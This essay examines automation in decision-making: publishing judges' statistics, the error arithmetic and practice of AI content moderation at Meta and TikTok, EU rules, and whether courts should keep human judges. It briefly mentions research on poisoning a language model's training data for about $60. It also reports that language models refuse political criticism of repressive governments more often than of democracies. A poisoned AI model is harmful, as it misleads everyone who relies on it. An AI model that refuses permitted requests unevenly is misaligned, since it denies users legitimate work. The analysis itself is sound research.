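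France's Constitutional Council upheld the law, reasoning that profiles of judges could lead to pressure on them and to litigants choosing a court for its likely result. Both dangers are real. A judge publicly identified as giving the lowest sentences in the country may start to give higher ones, and a rich litigant can afford better statistics than a poor one. But the ban also hides the kind of disparity that *Refugee Roulette* exposed, which most harms the people assigned to strict judges.

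The United States does the opposite. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a research organisation, publishes the asylum decisions of immigration judges by name, and the Social Security Administration does the same for its disability judges. Companies sell lawyers similar profiles of federal judges. An asylum seeker can therefore find out if her judge refuses nearly everyone, though she usually cannot switch to another judge. Immigration judges work for the Department of Justice, which can also see these figures, so a government that wanted fewer grants of asylum could use them to decide which judges to remove.

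Private feedback avoids some of these problems. Glaze and colleagues describe how SSA officials showed federal judges charts of why each district court sent disability cases back to the agency. Most of the judges had never seen detailed data about their own decisions. A court could give each judge her own figures and her colleagues' anonymized figures, and publish only the range. The public would then know that one judge grants 5% of applications and another 88%, but would have to rely on the court to address the difference.

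## How is the work divided in online moderation?

Online platforms receive too much content for people to check it all, so software has to screen almost everything first. A busy judge may decide a few thousand cases a year. People produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or at least two billion a day, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). A moderator who spends 30 seconds on each item and works seven hours a day can check 840, so checking even one billion items a day would take about 1.2 million moderators. The platform can still choose which posts the software may remove alone, which go to a person, and who hears complaints about mistakes made by either.

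### From upload to appeal

When someone uploads a picture, the platform first compares it with material it has already banned. To do this quickly, it compares hashes, strings of characters that identify the files. *Common Automation Models*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, describes two kinds of hash. With the first, changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so the platform finds only exact copies. With the second, similar pictures get similar hashes, so the platform also finds altered copies, but an attacker can craft a harmless picture that matches a banned one.

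Matching works best for known images of child sexual abuse, because no context makes them acceptable. It works badly for war footage, which a terrorist group may post as propaganda and a human rights group as evidence. It also repeats any mistake in the database of banned material. In a 2022 case reported by The Verge Today, Meta's database contained a political cartoon of Colombian police officers beating a man, so the software flagged it for removal whenever people posted it. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won. Yet Meta left the cartoon in the database until the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, took up the case.

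If a post matches nothing, a classifier (a model trained to sort posts into categories) scores it for each kind of violation. A separate system then deletes the post, shows it to fewer people, sends it to a moderator or leaves it alone (Meta, *How enforcement technology works*, 2022). In an example from TSPA, the platform automatically removes posts that score above 0.99 and queues those between 0.8 and 0.99 for human review.

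Users can report posts that scored too low, and software handles some of these reports too. Reports are not very reliable evidence. For example, scammers have filed mass false reports against Instagram users to try to take over their accounts.

Users whose posts are removed can usually appeal to the platform. TSPA notes that platforms tend to automate appeals and quality checks less than first decisions, because they are meant to catch earlier errors. A few cases then go to an outside body, such as the Oversight Board or, in the EU, a certified dispute body.

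### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a platform receives 1 billion posts a day and 0.1% of them, or 1 million, break a rule. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%. It correctly flags 950,000 posts but wrongly flags 1% of the other 999 million, or about 10 million, so 8.7% of its flags are right. If the platform deleted everything flagged, it would delete more than ten acceptable posts for each one that broke a rule.

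If b is the share of posts that break a rule,

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b)).

When violations are rare, the share of flags that are correct depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. Catching every violation would raise that share only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while raising specificity to 99.9% would raise it to 49%.

The platform can get a similar effect by deleting only posts with very high scores. Suppose the classifier catches 60% of violations at a high threshold and wrongly flags one acceptable post in 10,000. The platform automatically deletes posts above this threshold and sends moderators those with lower scores, down to a second threshold. The table compares two options for the second threshold, the original one and a stricter one at which the classifier catches 85% of violations in total and wrongly flags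 0.2% of acceptable posts.

| | Posts a day | Posts that break a rule | Share that break a rule | Moderators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic removal | 700,000 | 600,000 | 86% | None |
| Human queue, original threshold | 10.2 million | 350,000 | 3.4% | 12,200 |
| Human queue, stricter threshold | 2.1 million | 250,000 | 12% | 2,600 |

Automatic removal is right six times out of seven, but it deletes about 100,000 acceptable posts a day. The stricter threshold for the queue eliminates the need for most of the staff but leaves 100,000 more violations for users to find and report. The longer queue requires about 81 reviews for each extra violation it catches. Whether those reviews are worthwhile depends on how harmful the violation is, as with the deferral rule for medical scans. They surely are for a threat to a child and probably aren't for a crude insult, so a platform needs different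 thresholds for different rules. Meta also puts the most harmful content at the front of the queue, because its moderators used to spend too much time on minor or harmless posts.

The same arithmetic applies to human moderators. Suppose they recognise 90% of violations and wrongly delete 3% of acceptable posts. In the longer queue they would make 315,000 correct deletions and 297,000 wrong ones, so nearly half of their deletions would be mistakes, compared with a fifth in the shorter queue. Sending doubtful posts to a person is therefore a weak safeguard if nearly all of them are fine and the person is hurried.

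### Models that read the rules

When a platform that uses a classifier changes a rule, it has to collect new verdicts and retrain the classifier. A language model can judge a post against a written rule, so the platform only has to edit the rule's text. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a set-up in which the prompt combines an instruction, the policy and the post. The model returns a verdict with its reasoning and a probability that the post violates the policy.

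This works only if the model applies the policy it is given rather than a general notion of what is offensive. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, trained a small model to do this using conflicting examples, so that it could not succeed by memorising one policy. They report that it matched or beat the leading models of the time in seven areas of harm at 1% of their size, and it runs on a single consumer graphics card. Two of the authors work for Zentropi, the company that developed the model, so an independent test would be useful.

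Other models follow a written policy less well. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested several on posts from the social network Bluesky, whose policy is 3,014 words long. Only 242 of those words describe the categories, and the rest give reasons and enforcement details. Llama Guard, a model built for safety checks, did badly and still fell short when given the whole policy. People also judged nearly 35% of the unmoderated posts that resembled moderated ones to be unsafe. The share among all posts must be far lower. But a model trained on Bluesky's removals, with all other posts labelled acceptable, would learn to overlook such unsafe posts.

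Testing a model on posts that moderators have already picked out can also make it look better than it is. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), Google's Gemma 4, given the full policy, had an F1 score of 92% on moderated posts and 52% on a random sample. Violations are much rarer in a random sample, so false alarms make up a larger share of the posts flagged, as in the worked example.

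Automated moderation still often misjudges context. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined reclaimed slurs, which the people they once insulted now use among themselves. WildGuard, a model built for safety checks, correctly identified none of these uses, and only 37% of its verdicts were right. Even models that were better at telling friendly uses from hostile ones tended to treat the friendly ones as hateful or toxic. Specialised models were not consistently better or worse than general ones. David Hartmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2025 study of five commercial moderation services, which often removed reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate speech but missed hatred that used no obvious keywords.

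Different models can also classify the same text differently. In 2025, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes gave seven systems more than a million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people, and the systems often differed on whether the same sentence was hateful. A platform that switches models may therefore change what people can post without changing its rules.

The evidence on languages is thinner. Meta (2026) announced that its newer systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online and can interpret regional slang and code words. Its earlier systems covered about 80 languages. The announcement gives no error rate for any language. Meta's record is a reason to ask for one, since leaked documents showed that its software for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, according to EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026).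 Those documents are from about 2020 and concern older technology, but researchers in the region told EFF that excessive removal continues.

Satire and news reporting are hard for a related reason. They may use exactly the same words as a real violation. The Oversight Board has reported that Meta received over 7 million appeals against removals for hateful speech in February 2024. Most of those who appealed used a new option to explain the context, and of these, about one in three said the post was a joke and one in five said it was meant to raise awareness. Some of these explanations were surely excuses, but a model that reads only the post can't take any of them into account.

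### Checking moderators with a model

A model can also check a moderator's decisions, as software does with mammograms that a radiologist has cleared. The moderator decides first, the model then evaluates the same post, and if the results differ, the platform sends the post to a second moderator. Meta said in January 2025 that it had begun using language models for a second opinion on some posts before acting.

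Suppose a moderator judges 1,000 posts and gets 100 wrong. A model also gets 100 wrong, but its errors are unrelated to hers. Their decisions differ on 180 posts, and she is wrong on 90 of these and the model on the other 90. A second moderator who rereads the 180 posts will find that the first was wrong on half of them, compared with one in ten posts chosen at random, and can correct up to 90 of her 100 errors.

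The platform can estimate each moderator's error rate from the same comparison. If she errs at rate e and the model at rate m, they disagree on a share

d = e × (1 − m) + m × (1 − e),

which rearranges to

e = (d − m) / (1 − 2m).

If she disagrees with the model on 18% of posts (d) and the model is wrong on 10% (m), the formula correctly gives her error rate as 10%. A colleague who disagrees with the model on 26% of similar posts would have an error rate of 20%.

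This formula fails if the model learned from the moderator's verdicts. Suppose it has copied half of her mistakes and still makes 100 errors in total.

| Per 1,000 posts | Unrelated errors | Model copies half of her errors |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator's errors | 100 | 100 |
| Model's errors | 100 | 100 |
| Disagreements | 180 | 100 |
| Moderator's errors that the check finds | 90 | 50 |
| Her error rate according to the formula | 10% | 0% |

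Agreement between the moderator and the model rises from 82% to 90%, and by the formula she appears to make no mistakes, but the check catches far fewer of the mistakes she does make. If everyone on a team except one moderator has misunderstood a rule, a model trained on the team's decisions will flag that moderator, much as the sentencing software alerted only the judge who applied the new law.

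In 1979, Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how accurate each labeler is without using a model. Several people label the same posts. A computer takes the majority answer as a first guess, estimates each person's error rate against it, gives the more accurate people more weight and repeats the process until the estimates settle. The method identifies careless individuals well, but if most people make the same mistake, it treats that mistake as the correct answer.

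To check the moderators and the model, the platform needs verdicts that come from neither. Policy specialists can label a random sample without seeing the answers of either, as in an audit. A separate model that applies the written policy may also help, because it need not have learned the team's habits, though it has biases of its own, such as a tendency to flag reclaimed slurs. No platform seems to have published a trial of this kind of check, so its benefit in practice is unknown.

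### What Meta and TikTok have changed

In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on topics such as immigration and gender. It stopped using software to search for less serious violations and waited for users to report them instead. It also required more confidence before its software removed a post. Meta estimated at the time that one or two in every ten removals were mistakes.

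By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) claimed that enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by more than 75%. One would expect a large fall from removing fewer posts, so it does not mean that each decision had become more accurate. Meta's "precision", the share of removals that were correct, is a better measure of accuracy.

| Meta's own figures | Facebook | Instagram |
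|---|---|---|
| Precision, third quarter of 2025 | More than 90% | More than 87% |
| Precision, end of June 2026 | About 91% | About 92% |

The 2026 figures come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Even at this level, there are many mistakes. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reports Meta's count of over 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and over 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or more than half a million a day across the two platforms.

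Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that staff label a sample of removed posts, sometimes with two people reviewing each post and a third settling disagreements. The precision figure therefore measures how closely Meta's removals follow its own rules as its staff interpret them. It does not count violations that stayed up, so a platform can improve its precision by removing only the most obvious cases.

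Meta tracks the violating content that stays up by its "prevalence", the share of all views that go to such content, and reports that this stayed level in most areas. Loosening the rules would by itself lower prevalence, since posts that Meta now permits no longer count. The figure also depends on how reviewers label the samples. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose, which Meta attributed to better training for its reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that AI will now help measure prevalence. If that AI resembles the models that remove posts, it may miss the same posts they do, which would make the measured prevalence too low.

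The second change was to staff. In March 2026 Meta announced that AI would take over much of the work of its thousands of outside contractors over the next few years, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to switch only where AI has consistently outperformed existing methods in tests, including comparisons with its most experienced reviewers. People will still write the rules, report crimes to the police and make the final decision on appeals against the loss of an account. Meta says that in early tests AI found twice as much sexual solicitation as the company's review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

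Meta has quickly shifted moderation work from people to language models. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites a June *Financial Times* report that the models had already replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta wanted them to handle 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* includes Meta's claim that the models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. An insider said the models were not ready and still removed or hid harmless posts without enough oversight.

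Both accounts could be true. An average improvement of 13% is compatible with serious new errors in particular languages or on satire, and Meta has not published the figures that would show whether there are any. The models also learned from reviewers' past decisions. As Meta dismisses reviewers, it will have fewer new human decisions to correct the models with.

Automation can also produce many errors at once, more than one moderator could make in a shift. A bug once led Twitter to suspend people for up to 12 hours for writing the word "Memphis". Meta reports that a bug more than doubled its wrong removals for a brief period in late 2025.

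TikTok has made similar cuts. More than 400 of its trust and safety staff in London left in 2025, and in 2026 it announced about 300 job losses in Ireland, according to Capital's *TikTok a anunțat concedieri masive în echipele de moderare*. Begeek's *TikTok réduit ses équipes de modération aux États-Unis* (2026) reports that it cut another 250 jobs in the United States and planned to close its Nashville office. Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026) describes a move to "AI-first moderation". The company calls this a reorganisation and did not attribute the July cuts to AI, according to Lo's *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year*.

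TikTok says automated systems found and deleted 97% of the material it removed between January and April 2026. This figure measures how much of the volume software handles, but not how many removals were correct. A platform could reach 97% by deleting vast amounts of spam while people decided nearly every difficult case. Moderators told reporters that the software mistakes hand gestures for guns and stains on walls for blood, and that users evade it with combinations of emoji.

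### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms automate the first decision. But a platform that removes or restricts a post must normally send the author a statement of reasons, which identifies the rule and discloses whether software found the post or made the decision. All but the smallest platforms must also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission runs.

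Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs analysed 156 million statements from two months of late 2023. Platforms had used automation to find and decide most of the cases, but X reported using none, which is hard to believe for a platform of its size. Amaury Trujillo and colleagues studied the database's first 100 days and found X's entries the most inconsistent of the eight large platforms they compared. Platforms fill in the forms themselves, so the database may not accurately reflect what they do. It also does not show which decisions were right.

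If the author complains, the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone, and qualified staff must supervise the process. This leaves room for software to draft every answer and an employee to approve hundreds an hour, which would be as weak a check as the rushed signatures on screening letters. The reviewer also needs new information. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let people add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Without these, the reviewer has to judge a joke or a news report from the same text that misled the first decision-maker.

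An author who loses can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator, usually at little or no cost. According to the Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and reversed the platform's decision in 75% of the cases they closed. As with the appeals against American health insurers, this rate is weak evidence about decisions that nobody disputes. At least one large body, Appeals Centre Europe, also rules for the user by default if the platform does not hand over the disputed post. The disputes are very few compared with the billions of decisions in the database. The rulings are not binding, although platforms must engage with the process in good faith.

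### The Oversight Board and automation

The Oversight Board can issue binding decisions on individual posts, but only to Meta. Its *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) treats the design of automated systems as a central part of moderation, because classifiers now determine which posts are removed and which a person sees.

Two Oversight Board cases show the risks of automated removal. In 2020, Meta's software removed a Brazilian woman's post about breast cancer symptoms because it showed nipples, although Meta's rules allowed them in posts raising awareness of breast cancer. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Meta lowered the score a post needed for its software to remove it automatically. The software then removed a video of the aftermath of a strike near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and rejected the user's appeal, both without human review. Meta restored the video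 with a warning screen after the Board took up the case. The lower threshold may have caught more violent propaganda, but it also caught documentation of the war, and a person reviewing the appeal could have told the two apart.

The Board has continued to ask for human review at such points. In June 2026 it upheld Meta's permanent ban on an Instagram user who had threatened a journalist, but asked Meta to disclose the role of automation in such bans and to prioritise borderline cases for human review, according to Particle News' *Oversight Board upholds Instagram ban*. The digital rights group EFF goes further and recommends that automation should only help moderators, never replace them. Platforms could not follow this literally at a billion posts a day. The Board's approach is more practical, but it depends on Meta recognising borderline cases, and a classifier can give a high confidence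 score to a post it has misclassified.

Meta does not have to follow the Oversight Board's general recommendations. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. Meta's own figure is 80% of 326, but this includes recommendations whose feasibility it has only promised to explore.

The Oversight Board has also begun to examine language models directly. In July 2026, its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) evaluated models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The models refused requests for political criticism of repressive governments more than twice as often as requests for criticism of more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). The test covered what models will write, and a model that refuses to write a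 joke about a dictator might still allow one when moderating posts. Meta could check this by giving its moderation models the same joke about different leaders and comparing their decisions.

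## Should some decisions stay with people even if algorithms are more accurate?

Suppose a court decides 10,000 disputes a year between tenants and landlords over rent deposits. Its judges get 10% of them wrong, and a program that reads the same papers would get only 6% wrong. Replacing the judges would mean 400 fewer wrong decisions a year, so anyone who wants to keep them has to explain what justifies the extra errors. Briggs (2026), in *AI and Civil Justice*, calls this a "democratic question". Although Lord Briggs is a justice of the UK Supreme Court, he thinks the public should answer it, especially taxpayers, because they pay for the judges.

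### Reasons that led to the result

One argument for leaving verdicts to people is that a court owes a tenant who loses the real reasons for its decision, because without them she can't tell whether it misjudged her case. A language model can write fluent reasons for almost any verdict, but they may not describe what led the model to it. On this view, only a person can give the tenant the explanation the court owes her.

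AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a Nevada plan for rulings on unemployment benefits. Software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence and write a recommendation with its own analysis. A human referee would then sign or revise the recommendation. The aim is to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. That is hardly enough time to read a transcript, so a referee who signs after five minutes would be vouching for reasoning she has not done.

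Judges do not always give their real reasons either. In a 2016 experiment, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave American federal judges the simulated war crimes appeal described earlier. Legally irrelevant facts about the defendant swayed the judges, but their written reasons did not mention those facts.

A program is easier to examine in one respect, because a court can rerun the tenant's case with a different name or nationality and see whether the result changes, whereas a judge who reread the case would remember her decision. Written reasons are useful even when they are not the real ones, since an appeal court can check whether they support the result. The argument therefore makes a good case for giving reasons and testing them, but it favours a human judge only if her stated reasons are closer to her real ones than the program's are to how it reached its result, which is hard to establish.

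### A case on its own facts

In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) defends individual justice, which means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Trained models work by generalising, so Binns concludes that individual justice requires human judgement. Suppose a tenant broke a window to escape a gas leak. Most tenants who break windows should pay for them, and a program whose only input is a ticked box for "damage" will charge her too. A judge can recognise that the leak matters, even without having heard a similar case before.

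But the judge also generalises when she uses what she knows about gas, landlords and witnesses to decide whether to believe the story. A language model that reads the tenant's letter will probably notice the leak too, so the example counts against crude forms more than against machines. Individual judgement also makes decisions less consistent, because another judge may not believe the same story.

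One could still argue on moral grounds that only someone who could be in the tenant's position should judge her. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue similarly in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which the usual case for replacing flawed humans overlooks. Better accuracy would not refute the moral claim. But anyone who accepts it still has to decide how many extra wrong decisions such understanding is worth, and for a rent deposit the answer may be very few.

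### Sympathy, mercy and new law

Briggs says that judges dispense "justice, equity and mercy", and that people may be better than robots at the last two, at least. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing head of the civil courts in England and Wales, has said AI cannot replicate human "emotion, idiosyncrasy, empathy and insight", according to The Independent's *Senior judge reveals AI could make court decisions ‘in minutes’*.

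*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated the war crimes experiment with the language model GPT-4o. The model responded to precedent, whereas the judges had responded to sympathy. Law students in the same experiment had behaved like the model. Posner and Saran also tried prompts meant to make the model decide more like a judge, but none succeeded.

*Silicon Formalism*, a 2026 follow-up, gave GPT-5 a case about a car accident that 61 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges did so 52% of the time. The case was designed to have a correct answer, so the test shows that the model follows the law where the law is clear, but reveals little about cases where it is unclear. Some judges also worked under a flexible standard instead of a strict rule, and a judge who uses the discretion it allows is not clearly wrong.

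A newspaper article excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that judges who respond to sympathy may be both weak and wise. Most people would call it mercy if a judge spared a defendant who had shown remorse, and bias if she spared one for being likeable, but a judge who is open to the first may well be open to the second. Some groups also receive less leniency than others. When judges in Virginia departed from risk scores, they tended to lengthen the sentences of Black defendants.

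Lawmakers could write some mercy into the rules, for example by giving tenants in hardship more time to pay, and a program could then apply those rules to everyone equally. But lawmakers can do this only for the kinds of hardship they have thought of.

Judges also change the law by deciding new kinds of cases, and Vos points out that a model reflects the thinking of the time when it was trained. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, warns that automation could stop the law from developing. If a program settles every deposit dispute the way judges did last year, judges will make no new rulings for it to learn from.

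A court could keep judges for appeals and test cases. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) expects people to keep making the final decisions about basic rights and developing legal principles. But they will need practice. Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) quotes Lord Sales, the Supreme Court's deputy president, on how lawyers learn: "You read 50 cases and gradually develop a sense of which cases matter." He suggests that some lawyers may have to train without AI so that they can check its work later.

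### Someone to answer for the decision

A higher court can overrule a judge, and the state can remove her for misconduct, but nobody can discipline a program. If whoever takes away someone's money or freedom should be accountable for it, a person should make the decision.

Judges are less accountable in practice than this suggests. In England and the United States, a litigant generally cannot sue a judge for a wrong ruling. Her main protection is an appeal, and courts could also allow appeals against a machine's ruling. A government could promise to compensate anyone its program wronged, which would help the tenant more than a reprimand for the judge.

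Having a person sign the rulings may not make anyone more accountable. In a speech reported in Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026), Vos predicted that a judge who receives 1,000 decisions will approve the machine's recommendations because of pressure on time and money. If they all arrived in one seven-hour working day, she would have about 25 seconds for each. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, Lord Sales thinks this danger grows as AI improves, because people accept answers from a machine that is usually right, and the person overseeing it gradually starts approving them without checking.

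Briggs also worries about who owns the technology. British judges swear to do justice without fear or favour, but the AI is supplied by a few large, mostly American companies that owe the country no such loyalty. A state can reduce this dependence by building its own systems. Ferrari (2026) reports that Brazilian courts are doing this.

### One mistake for everyone

The judges in the deposit court make different mistakes from one another, while every copy of a program makes the same ones. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 tenants paid their deposits in cash, and the program wrongly treats all 600 as not having paid.

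| | Judges' errors | Program's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 600 tenants who paid in cash | 60 | 600 |
| 9,400 other tenants | 940 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 |

The program makes fewer mistakes overall, but for a tenant who paid in cash, the chance of a correct decision has fallen from 90% to zero. If all 600 of these tenants appealed to a judge, about 540 would win, but all of them would lose again if the same program decided the appeals.

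However, once someone notices the problem with cash, a single correction fixes it for everyone. The judges' 1,000 errors have no common cause, and there will be about as many next year. Uniform errors are therefore worse than scattered ones mainly when nobody is looking for them. In a lecture reported in The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*, Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, warned of a "gradual drift" from standardised prompts and summaries to "standardised dispositions", with courts relying on technology that they cannot inspect.

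Someone could also cause a shared error on purpose, whereas a forger has to deceive judges one case at a time. A speaker in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* described research by Google scientists in which an attacker could plant a false fact in a language model's training data for as little as $60.

### A right to a better decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq has examined possible justifications for a right to a human decision and found none of them convincing. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he instead proposes a right to a better decision, whether made by a person or a machine. Human inconsistency is a good reason to take his proposal seriously. The Colombian asylum seekers in Miami all had their cases decided by people, and their chance of success was 5% or 88% depending on the judge.

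Huq's right would be harder to use, though. The tenant can easily show that no judge read her case. To show that she did not get the better decision, she would need error rates for the program and the judges, and these describe thousands of cases rather than hers. A regulator could collect these rates, so the right might work best as a duty on governments. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, would also give individuals a right to contest an AI's decision, based on due process, the legal guarantee of a fair procedure.

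People in Europe may already have a right to a human judge. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and Vos calls it "massively difficult" to say whether a machine could ever be one. He expects new legislation to deal with such questions. Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers have justified new human rights with moral claims, analysis of a problem and broad political support. Political support for a right to a human decision may weaken if Vos is correct that younger people are less hostile to quick, cheap rulings by machines.

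### People who get no hearing

Comparing the accuracy of judges and a program leaves out the people who never reach a judge. If the deposit court has time for only 6,000 of its 10,000 disputes, its judges decide 5,400 correctly and 600 wrongly, and the other 4,000 get no decision. The program would decide all 10,000, 9,400 of them correctly. Even a program that was wrong 30% of the time would decide 7,000 correctly, but it would also make 3,000 wrong rulings, and a wrong order to pay can be worse than a long wait. A backlog is therefore a good reason to use a program only if the program is accurate.

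Some courts and tribunals have very long queues. In Britain, 104,400 asylum appeals were waiting, nearly twice as many as a year before, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. Briggs cites a backlog of about 80 million cases in Brazil, where judges make an average of nine decisions per working day. That leaves little time for individual attention, about 47 minutes per decision in a seven-hour day. He expects a "tsunami" of small claims in England as people use chatbots to draft them in seconds, because judges need far longer to read each one.

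The obvious alternative is to hire more judges, but Briggs doubts that taxpayers will pay for them. The English civil courts used to make a surplus of about £100 million a year, but it disappeared in the pandemic, and the backlog in the criminal courts will probably get funding first. Still, a government that can send small claims to a machine has even less reason to hire judges. Machines would then decide cases for poorer people, whose disputes are often small, while richer people would still get judges. That may still be an improvement for people who now get no decision at all.

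### Do people find automated hearings fair?

People obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so a court also has to consider how its methods look to the public. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments on how fair people think AI judges are. According to the National Center for State Courts (2023), their scenarios included a refund for a damaged camera, bail before trial and a sentence for manslaughter, and the person concerned lost in each. Participants considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge.

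Giving people a hearing before the AI judge and making its decisions easier to interpret both narrowed this "fairness gap". The New York State Bar Association (2024) notes in its summary that in some circumstances people considered the AI court no less fair than a human one. Whether the gap closes depends on what the AI judge is compared with. A hearing presumably makes a human judge seem fairer too, so an AI judge with a hearing may still rate below a human judge with one. But where a court now decides small disputes on paper, the realistic alternative to a hearing before an AI may be a human judge who holds no hearing.

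*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* reports two experiments with 1,822 participants and a pooled analysis of 3,039. Participants agreed that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide the case. They trusted the algorithm less in emotionally complex cases than in technically complex or simple ones.

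People seem to object much less to algorithms that assist human decision-makers than to algorithms that replace them. For a 2023 paper, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach asked participants to rate the fairness of government decisions on policing, school admissions and refugee relocation, and varied how much a machine contributed. Participants gave the highest ratings to decisions that combined a machine's prediction with a large human role, and the lowest to fully automated decisions.

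These participants were judging imaginary cases, and someone who has waited two years for a real hearing might feel differently. Their ratings also measure only how fair a procedure seems. Participants might give a high rating to a chatbot that let the tenant talk for an hour, even if nothing she said could affect its decision. A court that relied on these findings should also check that what people say at the hearing can change the result.

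### What courts now allow

The English judiciary published a position statement in October 2026. As quoted by Legal Cheek, it forbids judges to let AI tools decide the outcome of a case or replace their own reasoning and discretion. The responsible judge must check and approve every AI output used in judicial work and remains fully accountable. The statement comes from Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI and Vos's successor. In 2023 Birss himself used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment, on a point where he already knew the answer and could recognise a good response.

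The boundary between helping and deciding is less clear in the immigration tribunals. Eastern Eye reports that judges there are allowed to use AI to summarise evidence, list the issues in dispute and enter those issues in a decision template, but not to analyse the case. But choosing the issues is part of the analysis, and if the list leaves out an asylum seeker's best point, a hurried judge may never consider it, even if she writes all the reasoning herself.

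Vos and Lord Sales would eventually allow more than the statement does. Vos expects machines to decide many routine cases, at first only when the parties agree. He suggests starting with calculations such as damages for personal injury, and would not impose a machine's ruling on anyone without legislation and "freely and fully informed consent". Lord Sales thinks courts might accept automated rulings in low-value civil disputes, especially with the parties' agreement.

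China's top court stated in 2022 that AI may not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced it becomes, and that only judges bear responsibility for rulings. But a judge there may have to justify departing from the software's norm to her superiors, so she can be fully responsible for a ruling she was not entirely free to make. Brazil's rules, as Briggs describes them, make judges personally responsible when they use a commercial language model but create no equivalent liability for the courts' own tools. Judges there may choose whether to tell the parties that they used AI, though the court's internal system must record it.

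Private bodies have gone further. Vos says that eBay handles 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them without human intervention. The American Arbitration Association has announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that are argued on documents alone and fall under a certain value. According to Legal Futures' *Vos*, the AI drafts the award and a human arbitrator reviews it. LBC's *AI is 'entering the courtroom to stay'* reports that Lord Pentland, Scotland's most senior judge, can imagine most civil disputes bypassing the courts. A ban on AI rulings in court would not prevent that and might encourage it.

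### Where the two sides still disagree

Briggs guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot settle a dispute over a second-hand kettle, but would want a judge when someone could lose their liberty, home or access to their children, or be financially ruined. Few people on either side of the debate would object to that as a starting point. The table's entries are judgements about five kinds of decision.

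| | Stakes | Consent | Appeal to a person | Are the aims agreed? | Would both sides accept automation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for a kettle | Low | Easy to obtain | Cheap enough if few people use it | Largely | Yes |
| Amount of damages for a broken leg | Moderate | Possible, as both sides want a quick answer | Easy to allow | Largely, where past awards give a scale | Yes, if both parties agree |
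| Eviction | A home | Doubtful for a tenant with no lawyer | Must come before the eviction | Partly | No |
| Bail | Liberty | Doubtful for someone in a cell | Must come within days | On attendance, but not on how much liberty to give up for it | No |
| Child custody | A childhood | Parents can agree, but the child cannot | Possible, but delay does harm | No | No |

Requiring both parties to consent to a decision by machine is less useful than it seems. A tenant who would otherwise wait two years for a judge is hardly free to refuse a machine that can decide today. If her landlord owes her money, he gains from the delay and will insist on a judge, so she can't get a quick decision when it would help her most. It would be better for her if the machine decided first and either party could then appeal to a person. If one in ten cases were appealed, judges would hear 1,000 deposit disputes a year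 instead of 10,000, though the people least able to complain might still lose out.

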